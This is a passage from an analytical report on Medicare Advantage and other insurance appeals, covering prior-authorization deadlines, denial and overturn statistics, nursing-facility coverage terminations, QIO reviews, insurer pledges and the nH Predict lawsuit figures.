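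Sometimes the insurer doesn't answer. If a Medicare Advantage plan doesn't give timely notice of its first decision, that failure counts as a refusal the patient can appeal, according to the text in Chan Robles' *Standard timeframes and notice requirements for organization determinations*. If the plan then misses the deadline for its reconsideration, the refusal stands and the plan must forward the case to C2C. An employer plan that doesn't follow the required procedures can no longer require the patient to finish its internal appeals before suing.

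These rules prevent an insurer from keeping an appeal stuck at one stage by not responding. If the insurer misses a deadline, the patient can go to another reviewer or a court, but none of the rules makes approval automatic, so the care remains uncovered by default in the meantime.

### What insurers' published figures show

The rule that introduced the seven-day limit also requires insurers to publish prior authorization figures every year. The first set, covering 2025, was due by 31 March 2026. KFF collected the figures from 14 large insurers with about 71 million members in the relevant plans.

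| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned | Median wait, standard | Median wait, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% | 1 day | 0.4 days |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% | 1 day | 0.8 days |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% | 0.9 days | 1 day |

The new Medicare Advantage denial rate is higher than the 7.7% that KFF found for 2024. One likely reason is that KFF weighted the new figures by insurers' membership, whereas the old rate counted every request equally. Insurers that require more prior-authorization requests tend to deny a smaller share of them, which lowered the old rate.

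First decisions on prior-authorization requests usually come much sooner than the law requires. A typical standard request got an answer in about a day when the limit was still 14 or 15 days, and KFF thinks electronic systems and AI are probably part of the reason.

The median doesn't show how long the slowest half of requests took. In Wisconsin, the median for standard requests was 1.0 day, but the average was 3.1 days. If three-quarters of them had taken exactly one day, the rest would have averaged more than nine. Insurers don't have to report how often they exceed the limits, so outsiders generally can't use the new figures to count missed deadlines.

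Memorial Hermann reported taking longer than 72 hours to decide 125 of its 2,052 urgent requests, or 6%. These delays affected 5% of the requests it approved and 30% of those it denied (27 of 89). Some or all of them may have been lawful extensions, and difficult cases take longer. Still, at this insurer, people who might need to appeal were much more likely than those whose requests were approved to have waited more than 72 hours for a decision.

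Like the older appeal statistics, the new figures leave out how long a reversal took, so remedy latency remains unmeasured.

### Waiting in hospital for a place in rehabilitation

The missing detail matters especially for hospital patients who are ready to move to a rehabilitation facility. KFF notes that insurers don't have to break their figures down by service, so a quick approval for a scan goes into the same median as a disputed rehabilitation stay. Scans may be so common that the median hides long waits for rehabilitation. These disputes are common too, since UnitedHealthcare alone was initially refusing most requests for inpatient rehabilitation by 2022.

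A stroke patient can spend ten extra days in a hospital bed even when the insurer and the outside reviewer meet every deadline. For example, her hospital might ask on a Friday morning to move her to a rehabilitation hospital and mark the request as urgent. The insurer refuses on Monday, her doctor appeals at once, and the insurer upholds its refusal on Thursday. The outside reviewer receives the file on Friday and approves the transfer the following Monday.

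She is safer in the hospital than at home, and she can get some therapy there, though usually less than in a rehabilitation hospital. The bigger danger may be that she stops waiting for the answer. If the insurer pays the hospital a fixed sum for her stay, each extra day costs the hospital money, and someone else may need the bed. If the insurer offers a nursing facility on the first Monday, her family and the hospital have good reasons to accept. Nobody will then find out whether her appeal would have succeeded a week later, and no delay will appear in the statistics.

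Better data may come from a voluntary CMS pilot in which Medicare Advantage insurers report by type of service. The government has indicated that it will make this reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year, but KFF expects the results to take several years.

### The 2025 pledges

In June 2025 health insurers with plans covering 257 million Americans promised six improvements to prior authorization, none of which shortens an appeal. They agreed to require it for fewer services, explain denials more clearly, and have medical professionals review every denial. They also agreed to honor a previous insurer's approval for 90 days when a patient switches plans, adopt a common electronic format for requests, and answer more requests in real time.

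Insurers' promise of faster answers is narrower than it may sound. *Insurers Promise to Speed Up Delays in Health Care Approvals* describes it as real-time answers to at least 80% of electronic requests by 2027, but in Becker's *Insurers’ prior authorization commitments, 1 year in*, the 80% applies to approvals. Under that version, an insurer that receives 100 electronic requests and approves 90 has to answer 72 of them instantly. It could take the full seven days over each of the ten refusals and still keep the promise. Leaving refusals out makes sense because few people want software to deny care in real time. Instant approvals could also free reviewers to handle harder cases sooner, but the people who most need a quick answer would benefit only indirectly.

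A year later, the industry group AHIP said that insurers had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11% reduction. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* reported in July 2026 that AHIP did not explain which services these were. If insurers dropped mainly the requests they nearly always approved, the change would save a lot of paperwork but prevent few denials. Federal officials had also raised the possibility of public dashboards to track progress, but none existed.

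*AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (Thornton, 2026) describes a common standard for electronic requests, covering most medical services, that insurers have promised to adopt gradually from 1 January 2027. Eight of the original signatories had not joined that commitment when AHIP announced it in April 2026, though one of them, EmblemHealth, later said it would. In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers agreed to reform prior authorization in the health plans they fund themselves, according to *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026). Self-funded plans cover most workers with employer insurance, and private employers publish no prior authorization figures for them.

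When insurers made their pledge, Medicare's director said that more than half of prior authorizations still went through by phone, fax or other paper-based means. The 2024 federal rule separately requires insurers to have working electronic connections for these requests by the same January date. Six weeks before that deadline, Heath (2026) reported in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that few insurers were prepared to switch on these connections and most were struggling to connect their computer systems.

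## Ending coverage of a nursing-facility stay

A Medicare Advantage patient can lose coverage of her stay in a skilled nursing facility as little as two days after she receives a notice. Her fast appeal goes directly to a Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), without a review by the plan first. The same procedure applies to home health care and comprehensive outpatient rehabilitation facilities. It also applies when a plan approves care for a limited period and doesn't renew the approval, so a plan that approves seven days at a time can't avoid an appeal by arguing that it never ended coverage.

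### From the notice to the decision

The facility delivers the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before coverage ends, even if its own staff think the plan is wrong. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the notice must give the date coverage ends, the date the patient starts to owe money, and instructions for appealing. It doesn't give the reason this patient no longer qualifies. The 2003 rule that created the procedure, CMS's *Medicare Program; Improvements to the Medicare+Choice Appeal and Grievance Procedures*, made the notice largely generic because most patients don't dispute the end of their care.

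A notice is valid only if the patient or her representative can understand it and signs and dates it. If a facility gives the notice to a patient with severe dementia who has no representative, the plan must keep paying until two days after a representative receives a valid notice. Refusing to sign does not extend coverage, because the facility records the refusal and treats that day as the date of receipt.

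The patient has until noon the day after she receives the notice to appeal, by phone or in writing. Facilities can deliver the notice as late as the close of business, so she may have only 19 hours, most of them outside office hours.

The QIO tells the plan about the appeal on the day it arrives. By the close of business that day, the plan must send the QIO its records and send the patient a detailed explanation, including the coverage rule it applied and the relevant facts of her case. The QIO must ask the patient what she thinks of those reasons. It must then decide by the close of business on the day after it receives the information it needs. The plan has the burden of proof, and the patient can submit evidence but doesn't have to. She may have less than one working day to answer the plan's reasons.

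### When a patient can owe money

The table follows a patient who receives her notice late on Monday 5 October 2026, appeals on Tuesday morning, loses, and asks for a second review on Wednesday evening. It treats 5 p.m. as the close of business.

| Time | What happens | Who pays for the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October, 5 p.m. | The facility delivers the notice, with coverage ending on Wednesday | Plan |
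| Tuesday, noon | The deadline for a fast appeal passes | Plan |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | The plan's records and detailed explanation are due | Plan |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | The QIO's decision is due | Plan |
| Thursday 8 October | The first day without coverage begins | Patient |
| Wednesday 21 October | The QIO's second decision is due | Patient, whom the plan repays if she wins |

Filing an appeal does not extend coverage, which stops on the date in the notice unless the QIO has already reversed the plan's decision. If the QIO sides with the patient on Wednesday, coverage continues without a break. If it sides with the plan, she finds out at five o'clock and would have to leave that evening to avoid owing anything. Most people in a nursing facility can't arrange that, so she will probably stay until Thursday and pay for the day. CMS anticipated this in 2003, when it calculated that a patient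 would face "a maximum of one day of financial liability". If a patient receives her notice on Monday morning and appeals at once, the decision is due on Tuesday, so she may have time to leave before she owes anything.

The one-day maximum depends on the QIO being on time and correct. If the plan sends its records late, the plan pays for the extra days. If the QIO causes the delay, the rule doesn't extend coverage. According to CMS's report to Congress, *The Administration, Cost, and Impact of the Quality Improvement Organization Program* (2026), QIOs met their time limits in 96.1% of these appeals and hospital-discharge appeals combined between May 2024 and September 2025. The combined figure doesn't show how many nursing-facility patients waited too long.

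A wrong decision can expose the patient to charges for much longer. She has 60 days to ask the QIO to reconsider, and the QIO then has up to 14 days to answer. If the facility charges $450 a day, as in the invented case of the woman who broke her hip, staying from 8 to 21 October would cost $6,300. The plan must repay her if she wins, but she owes the full amount if she loses. A patient who can't risk that much has to go home, even if she has met every deadline. The later stages of appeal have no deadlines for a decision, so she can't count on getting one while she still needs the care.

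### Appealing late or leaving early

Until recently, a patient who missed the noon deadline lost her right to the QIO's fast review and had to ask the plan to reconsider its own decision. Now the QIO must accept a late request and decide it as soon as possible. But when a request is late, the QIO doesn't have to decide by the next day, and the plan doesn't have to pay for delays it causes by sending records late.

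A patient who left the facility on or before the date in the notice used to lose the fast appeal altogether, even if she had already filed it. CMS (2024) ended this forfeiture and changed the rule on late appeals at the same time, which brought Medicare Advantage into line with traditional Medicare. The standard notice has reflected both changes since 1 January 2025, according to CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*. Some published copies of the rule are out of date, including FindLaw's, which is marked current as of 2 January 2025 but has the old text on both points. It could lead a patient to believe she has no appeal left.

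LeadingAge notes that patients often don't appeal because they couldn't afford the care if they lost, so they may leave instead. A patient who leaves early can now still appeal, but she gives up the remaining covered days. The fast-appeal rule doesn't require the facility to hold her bed, so if she wins after going home, she may have to find another facility and will already have missed some therapy.

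### Grijalva and the 2003 rule

The procedure goes back to *Grijalva v. Shalala*, a class action that members of Medicare managed-care plans brought in 1993. They argued that the government had failed to protect their rights when private plans denied, reduced or ended their care. A federal court in Arizona approved a settlement in December 2000. By then Medicare had an expedited appeal for plan members, but the government had designed it mainly for care that hadn't started. A patient whose care was ending had to wait at least six days for an independent decision, because the plan reviewed its own decision first.

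The settlement required the government to propose a faster procedure but not to adopt it. The proposal it published in January 2001 would have given nursing-facility patients four days' notice and continued their coverage until at least noon on the day after they learned that the reviewer had sided with the plan. Patients still lack that continued coverage, which would have let those who appealed on time wait for the answer without running up a bill.

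Plans and providers told CMS the proposal was unworkable. They said nursing homes decide on a discharge at most 48 hours ahead, and that notices issued four days in advance would lead patients to appeal dates that might later change. Some also worried that patients who recovered unexpectedly fast would stay longer than they needed. Groups representing patients generally supported the proposal.

In the final rule, CMS cut the notice to two days and dropped the guarantee of coverage during the appeal. It gave plans less time to send their records so that the process would still finish soon after the notice. CMS explained that Medicare law generally protects patients from the cost of waiting for an appeal only in hospital, and that it had no authority to make plans pay for care that a reviewer later found unnecessary. (Hospital patients still have this protection.)

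A patient's condition can change a lot in four days, so the objection to four days' notice was reasonable, but it doesn't justify ending coverage before a decision that is due within two days. CMS justified that by its reading of the statute and its duty not to impose inappropriate costs on plans. It did require plans to pay for extra days when a notice was invalid or records were late, so a patient's protection from the bill depends partly on whether the plan or facility made a procedural mistake.

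### How often reviewers agree with plans

Two companies, Acentra Health and Commence Health, act as QIOs for these appeals nationwide. Between May 2024 and September 2025 they handled 625,608 Medicare Advantage appeals against the end of post-acute care, or about 1,200 a day. CMS reports that the QIOs agreed with the decision to end coverage in 51% of them. In traditional Medicare they handled 71,453 such appeals and agreed in 59%.

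The second reviews are more worrying. Medicare Advantage patients requested 96,897 of them, about three for every ten appeals they had lost. The QIOs upheld the end of coverage in only 58%. In the other 40,000 or so cases, the QIO did not uphold its own first decision. Some patients probably supplied better evidence the second time, so not all of the first decisions were careless mistakes. But the patient had already lost coverage unless the second decision came before the date in the notice.

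These figures count appeals, and one patient may file several. They also include appeals over home health care and outpatient rehabilitation, not just nursing-facility stays. The number of Medicare Advantage appeals rose 28.3% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, compared with 8.6% for post-acute appeals in traditional Medicare.

It has also become harder to check the reviewers' work. In February 2025 the government ended a survey of patients' experiences with the QIOs and a contract under which an outside organization tested whether the QIOs' appeal decisions were consistent. Both cuts were part of a federal drive to reduce spending on contracts.

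### Repeated notices

A patient who wins can receive another notice almost immediately. The rule requires a new notice before coverage ends again, but it sets no minimum period between the reversal and that notice. If the patient in the table had won on Wednesday, the plan could have issued a new notice on Thursday and ended coverage on Saturday. Sometimes the QIO specifies how many more days the plan must cover, and coverage ends after those days without another notice.

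Lipschutz, in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, describes how often this happens. He writes for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helps patients with appeals. One of its clients, an 80-year-old UnitedHealthcare member recovering from a hip operation, had to file more than ten appeals during one stay. The board chair of a national nursing-home association said he had helped residents of his own facilities appeal up to 12 times, and that they won every time.

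The best data come from Acentra, the QIO for 29 states. It reviewed nursing-facility terminations between May 2024 and April 2025, according to Lipschutz, and presented the results in January 2026. Medicare Advantage members made up only 51.6% of Medicare beneficiaries in its states but filed 93% of the nursing-facility appeals it handled, so they filed about 12 times as many appeals per person as people in traditional Medicare. Acentra judged that 92% of the Medicare Advantage patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when they received the notice, and that 72% were at high risk of decline, injury or readmission if they left.

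Repeats within the same stay made up 27% of the notices to Medicare Advantage patients. Acentra also reported an average of 2.7 repeats per patient, presumably counting only patients who received any. Its reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of appeals against repeat notices. One patient received 12 notices. Acentra's chief medical officer said the repeats often came at regular intervals, such as weekly.

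Lipschutz and CMS both report the 92% figure, but neither explains how Acentra chose the cases, and CMS says the review ended in February 2025 rather than April. A QIO normally sees a patient's records because she has appealed. If Acentra used those files, the figure describes patients who objected to leaving. They were probably sicker than those who went home willingly, so the figure would be weak evidence about the notices that nobody appealed.

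That figure is also hard to reconcile with Acentra's own decisions. The American College of Physician Advisors' newsletter for doctors who handle hospitals' coverage disputes, *News to Note* (2026), citing the same presentation, reports that Acentra sided with Medicare Advantage patients in 48% of cases. If both figures described the same patients, at least 44% of them would have lost their appeals while still needing skilled care. It seems more likely that the special review covered a different group or used a looser test of need than Medicare's coverage rules. The 48% is the better guide to how often plans are wrong when patients appeal, and it is close to the national figure.

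The small number of appeals in traditional Medicare does not prove that patients leave at the right time either. No private plan reviews those stays every few days, and the American College of Physician Advisors points out that patients most often leave on day 20, the last day before daily copayments begin. Recovery is unlikely to follow the copayment schedule this closely, so some patients probably stay longer than they need to and others leave too soon because of the cost.

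CMS reports that in Medicare Advantage, facilities often issued notices around day 15, which it takes as a sign that administrative timelines, rather than individual recovery, were guiding the decisions. Scheduling reviews around a forecast such as nH Predict's could produce this pattern, but a fixed calendar with no software would produce it too. Nearly 40% of the facilities' records also lacked patient-specific goals, which makes it hard for a plan or reviewer to tell whether more therapy would help.

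### Mrs. S

Lipschutz describes Mrs. S, an 82-year-old woman in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis who fell out of her wheelchair and broke her leg. After a hospital stay, she entered a nursing facility for daily therapy, hoping to return to the apartment she shared with her husband. Her doctors expected this to take at least eight weeks. Her plan issued the first termination notice after seven days, when she still needed round-the-clock care and a mechanical lift to get out of bed.

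She appealed that notice and five more over the next six weeks. She spent an estimated 20 hours a week gathering medical records, talking to her clinicians, and calling the insurer and the QIO. During this time she developed deep pressure wounds. After the last denial she left the facility, worn down by the process. Her wounds got worse, and surgeons had to amputate her leg.

This short account comes from an organization that campaigns against such terminations, and it omits the plan's side. It is unclear whether Mrs. S lost her last appeal or gave up. The wounds developed while she was still in the facility, so its care may have contributed, and she might have lost the leg even if she had stayed.

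Still, the case illustrates a harm that remedy latency doesn't measure, which is having to win appeal after appeal. Mrs. S was still in the facility after several notices, so her earlier appeals had probably succeeded in time, with little or no gap in coverage. But if a patient has a 77% chance of winning each appeal, her chance of winning six in a row is only about 21%. A patient who is obviously very ill should have better odds, but she also has to find the energy to appeal each time, and the plan can end her coverage the first time she loses or doesn't appeal.

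### Limits on the next notice

Since 2024, CMS's continuity-of-care rule has required a plan's approval for a course of treatment to remain "valid for as long as medically necessary to avoid disruptions in care". The plan must take account of Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history and her clinician's recommendation. But the plan still makes the first judgment about when care stops being necessary, so the rule may not prevent repeated terminations. A plan that thinks a patient has recovered can send a termination notice and believe it is complying.

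If a patient has already won an appeal during the same stay, CMS has required since January 2025 that the plan's detailed explanation state what has changed in her condition since that appeal. The QIO can check whether that change occurred, and a plan that can't name one should lose the appeal. But the plan sends the detailed explanation only after the patient appeals, so a patient who is too tired to appeal a fourth time never receives it.

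Lipschutz argues that Acentra's findings show that plans pay too little attention to this duty, and wants CMS to move it from guidance into regulation, with escalating penalties. The findings are weak evidence of inattention, because eight months of the review period came before the duty took effect. Figures for a full year under the new instructions would be a fairer test.

The Center for Medicare Advocacy has also proposed barring plans from issuing a new notice for at least 14 days after they lose an appeal. It was responding to a proposed rule for 2024, in which CMS mentioned complaints about plans that sent a second notice a day or two after coverage resumed and asked whether patients should get more than the usual two days' notice. CMS didn't adopt a longer period and, according to Lipschutz, has not returned to the question.

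Plans have reason to review stays often because some patients recover quickly. Plans and providers raised the same concern about the longer notice proposed in 2001. If a patient wins an appeal and is well enough to leave four days later, a 14-day bar could make the plan pay for ten unnecessary days, or $4,500 at $450 a day. The cost would usually be lower, since the patient and her doctor could still agree on an earlier discharge and most people want to go home. But some patients would stay because the plan was paying, and facilities might encourage them to.

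A compromise would allow an earlier notice if the plan could prove a significant change in the patient's condition. The Center wants plans to meet this kind of higher burden of proof, particularly when the facility disagrees with the termination. The compromise would let plans respond to real recoveries while making it harder to justify sending a notice every week regardless of the patient's condition. To spare patients like Mrs. S another appeal, though, someone other than the plan would have to check the evidence before the notice went out.

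## Who appeals, and what overturned denials show

Medicare Advantage plans reverse most denials that patients challenge, but patients challenge few denials. The most detailed figures for nursing-facility care come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 parent companies in the study insured 29.3 million people, 86% of Medicare Advantage members at the time.

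*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a MedPage Today article, reports that the companies received about 109,400 requests and denied around 13,500 of them (12%). Patients and their providers appealed 2,445 of the denials (18%), and the plans themselves reversed 2,313 of those (95%) before any outside reviewer saw the case.

UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them, which would leave about three of roughly 1,000 denials standing. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that UnitedHealth largely drove the high overall reversal rate. But the other 18 companies together reversed about 91% of the denials appealed to them, so frequent reversals aren't unique to UnitedHealth.

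UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of all the requests, for UnitedHealth and other insurers, and denied 14%. Plans that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, plans reversed 97%. They reversed nearly as large a share of the other appealed denials, and by UnitedHealth's account, coordinators had stopped using naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, for prior authorization a year earlier. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* therefore goes too far in treating the 97% as a measure of how often the algorithm gets the decision wrong.

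Denial rates differed most by where patients lived. Plans and their contractors denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some plans said these residents could return to their nursing home and have occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others said that some residents were too impaired, including cognitively, to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. Either reason may be true of a particular resident, but LeadingAge suspects that cost matters too, since Medicare coverage pays for the entire skilled nursing stay.

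Plans reversed appealed denials much less often for the two more expensive kinds of facility. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion study from the same month, found that plans reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions for weeks at a time. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at Humana to 86% at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan.

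### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 95% reversal rate covers only the denials that somebody appealed, so it doesn't show how often plans were wrong overall. Of every 100 nursing-facility denials, patients appealed 18 and plans reversed about 17. Suppose every reversal corrected a mistake and the one denial that survived appeal was right. Then the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 17, if all 82 unappealed denials were right, to 99, if all 82 were wrong.

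The table applies the same calculation to the other facilities and to KFF's 2024 figures for all services.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Wrong denials per 100, minimum | Wrong denials per 100, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 | 99 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 | 82 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 | 77 |
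| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9 | 98 |

The gap between the minimum and the maximum always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both by the same amount.

The overturn rate can also mislead about where the problem is worst. It is more than twice as high for nursing facilities as for rehabilitation, yet the minimums are close, at 17 and 13. But plans denied and then approved about 2 of every 100 requests for a nursing facility, compared with 7 for rehabilitation and 8 for a long-term care hospital.

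According to Healthcare Dive, the investigators said they could not tell from their data which denials were inappropriate. They did conclude that plans had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, which is hard to dispute given the 2,313 reversals.

### Do patients appeal the strongest cases?

The true error rate within this range depends mostly on how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 95 of every 100 nursing-facility denials were wrong. If they were wrong half as often, the figure is about 56, and if one in ten unchallenged denials was wrong, it is 25.

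Doctors probably appeal mainly the denials they think they can overturn, which would make the unappealed denials sounder than the rest. The table fits this, since success rates for the three kinds of facility fall as the share of denials appealed rises. But the facilities differ in other ways, and Kaiser's plans don't fit the pattern in KFF's figures. Their members appealed only 1.6% of denials, the lowest share of any large insurer, and also had the lowest success rate, at 51%.

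The trend over time is better evidence. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and plans reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped noticeably. It seems that many of the denials people would appeal next, if the appeal rate kept rising, are about as likely to be overturned as the ones they appeal now, but the trend doesn't support that conclusion for all the other 88%.

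The only direct check suggests a much lower figure. In an earlier study, the inspector general's investigators reviewed 247 prior authorization denials and objected to 33 of them, or 13%, according to the insurers' trade group AHIP, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). AHIP added that the main concern in many of the 33 was unclear government guidance on coverage criteria. So for Medicare Advantage denials in general, a guess near the table's minimum is more reasonable than one near 80%.

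Nursing-facility denials are probably wrong more often than average, because reversals alone account for 17 in 100. Finding out how much more often requires reading the case files. The HHS inspector general plans to do this for all three kinds of facility in a series announced this year, *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care*.

### The insurers' explanation

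AHIP mainly objects that the investigators left out the reasons for the denials, according to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). A plan may refuse a request because a document is missing, the facility is outside its network or the policy excludes the service, without judging whether the patient needs the care. AHIP says that when a plan reverses a denial, it is often because the doctor's office has sent information that was missing the first time. In that case, both decisions were correct given the information the plan had at the time.

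AHIP also defends the scrutiny itself. It cites an earlier inspector general's estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary, as well as wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. It argues that Medicare Advantage keeps people healthier, citing an analysis it commissioned that found 71% fewer preventable hospitalizations than in traditional Medicare. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which represents the plans, adds that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since dropped more than 15% of prior authorizations in Medicare Advantage.

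If half of the 17 reversals came after missing documents were supplied, and the original refusals were correct on what the plan had seen, the minimum would fall from 17 to about 8 or 9. But it makes little difference to the patient whether the plan misjudged the file or the hospital forgot a page, because either way she waited for care she was entitled to.

Missing paperwork can't easily explain the whole pattern either. The same hospital staff often request both nursing-facility and rehabilitation stays, and it would be odd if they left out key documents mainly for nursing facilities. Insurers also differ too much for missing paperwork to be the explanation, unless some require far more documents or are much quicker to deny an incomplete request than to phone for the missing item. AHIP's other two administrative reasons don't explain much, because an appeal rarely gets an excluded service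 covered.

The $5.7 billion is a good reason to examine rehabilitation requests closely for waste, but it doesn't explain why plans refused nursing-facility stays that they later approved.

### When a plan gives in

Plans may reverse some denials to avoid losing before the outside reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that such a loss hurts a plan's star rating, Medicare's published quality score. A plan that expects few appeals may prefer to give in to the ones it gets.

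In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay. Plans' reversal rates are highest for nursing facilities and lowest for long-term care hospitals. Plans may be conceding the cheaper disputes and fighting the more expensive ones, though stricter coverage criteria for the more expensive facilities could have the same effect.

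Denying stays would still be profitable if a plan conceded every appeal. A plan that refused 100 nursing-facility stays and conceded all 18 appeals would avoid paying for 82 stays, worth about $1.3 million at the average price, less whatever it spent on home care or therapy instead. This gives insurers an incentive to deny stays, but it doesn't prove that any insurer set out to exploit it.

The denials that plans concede are probably mostly weak ones, because an outside reviewer is unlikely to overturn a sound denial. If plans sometimes concede denials they believe were correct, the number of reversals overstates the number of errors.

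Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole that plans should have to explain each reversal. The explanation would show whether someone had misread the file, the billing code had been corrected, or the patient had got worse. The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the service and the contractor, but CMS did not say whether it agreed.

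UnitedHealth has the files to investigate its own reversals, but its latest published audit did not. In *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, Parduhn (2026) reported in November that the audit found minor problems in how the insurer writes its medical policies but did not evaluate how it applies them.

### Why most denials go unchallenged

Some people don't appeal because the denial was right, or because they are content with the alternative. Many others don't because they are ill. "Appealing an insurance issue is taxing on a good day," Yaver told Connole, and it is harder from a hospital bed. Patients with cognitive decline may not be able to appeal at all, and the relatives who take over are often dealing with this kind of care for the first time. The nursing-home residents whom plans judged too impaired for therapy must be among the least able to contest that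 judgment.

Illness can't be the whole explanation, because denials for long-term care hospitals, whose patients are some of the sickest, were appealed at twice the rate of denials for nursing facilities. Presumably hospitals and doctors filed most of those appeals, since they have the records and staff to do it and the hospital needs to free the bed. Whether a patient appeals may depend less on her own determination than on whether a provider has a reason to do it for her. This might also explain Kaiser's very low appeal rate. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

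Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes what patients tell the center's helpline, where nearly a third of calls are questions about denials. Callers struggle to understand what their plans have sent them. Some don't know how to begin an appeal, and others can't wait for one to finish. Because the account relies on helpline calls, it misses people who gave up without asking anyone for help.

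People have 65 days to appeal a refused admission, so the deadline probably stops few of them, but the noon deadline for appealing the end of a stay is easy to miss. Fear of a bill can affect patients waiting in hospital for a nursing facility place as well as those already in one. Patients who are waiting may owe a daily copayment at the hospital, as KFF points out, so even an appeal they win can cost them money.

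Many patients leave before their appeal is decided. Appeals over nursing-facility admissions took six days on average, according to LeadingAge, and 17% took ten days or more. The limit for urgent appeals is 72 hours, so either many of these appeals followed the slower timetable for non-urgent cases or the six days include the wait for the first decision. Patients who expect such a wait may never appeal.

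Evidence on which patients give up is weak. KFF's figures are totals for whole insurance contracts, so they can't show whether people who are poor or live alone appeal less often. The law firm behind the UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges in its complaint, as quoted by KTNV, that the companies "bank on the patients' impaired conditions, lack of knowledge and lack of resources". For the reasons above, insurers plausibly benefit from all three, but the court will have to establish whether they planned on it.

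### Software that writes appeals

Language models can turn a denial letter and medical records into a draft appeal within minutes. That should help callers who don't know how to begin, and doctors who would otherwise spend an evening writing the letter. If these tools led people to appeal 50% of nursing-facility denials instead of 18%, and plans still reversed 95% of those appealed, reversals per 100 denials would rise from 17 to about 48. The success rate would probably fall as people appealed weaker cases, but it would have to fall below 35% before there were fewer reversals than now.

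More appeals would also narrow the range of possible error rates and make it much less profitable for plans to deny first and concede later. A plan that now concedes 18 appeals would have to pay for 50 stays or start defending its denials.

The drafts would do less to shorten the wait. If people had appealed every nursing-facility denial in June 2024, plans would have had five and a half times as many appeals to decide, and without more reviewers or faster software of their own, each patient would have waited longer. A patient with dementia would also still need someone to sign the letter for her, and her copayment would still be due while she waited. The same software may be more useful for checking that nothing is missing from the first request before it goes out. If AHIP is right about the cause of most reversals, that check would prevent both the denial and the wait.

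### The 90% and the 0.2% in the UnitedHealth complaint

The lawsuit over nH Predict made two figures widely known. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the program had "a 90% error rate" and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both figures.

Healthcare Dive reported when the suit began that the plaintiffs claim more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. This overturn rate doesn't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts, which would require comparing the number of days the program estimated with the number patients turned out to need. A forecast could also be badly wrong without causing a denial.

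Healthcare Dive attributes the 0.2% figure to a KFF analysis of denials in 2021, but it almost certainly doesn't describe Medicare Advantage. It matches what KFF found for claims under plans sold on the federal marketplace, mostly to people too young for Medicare. Medicare Rights Center reports that 11% of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed in 2021.

If patients really had appealed only 0.2% of denials, winning 90% of those appeals also wouldn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. Out of 10,000 denials, they would have appealed 20 and won 18, and the other 9,980 might all have been right or all have been wrong.

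## Evidence of harm during the wait

Doctors often report that patients get worse while waiting for an insurer to approve care. Yet most large studies of nursing-facility patients find that shorter stays do little or no harm on average. The most reliable of these studies are natural experiments, in which some patients get less care for reasons unrelated to their health. Comparisons of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare are less reliable because people choose which to join. Surveys and individual cases are weaker still, since they can suggest that harm happens but can't show how often.

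### What doctors report

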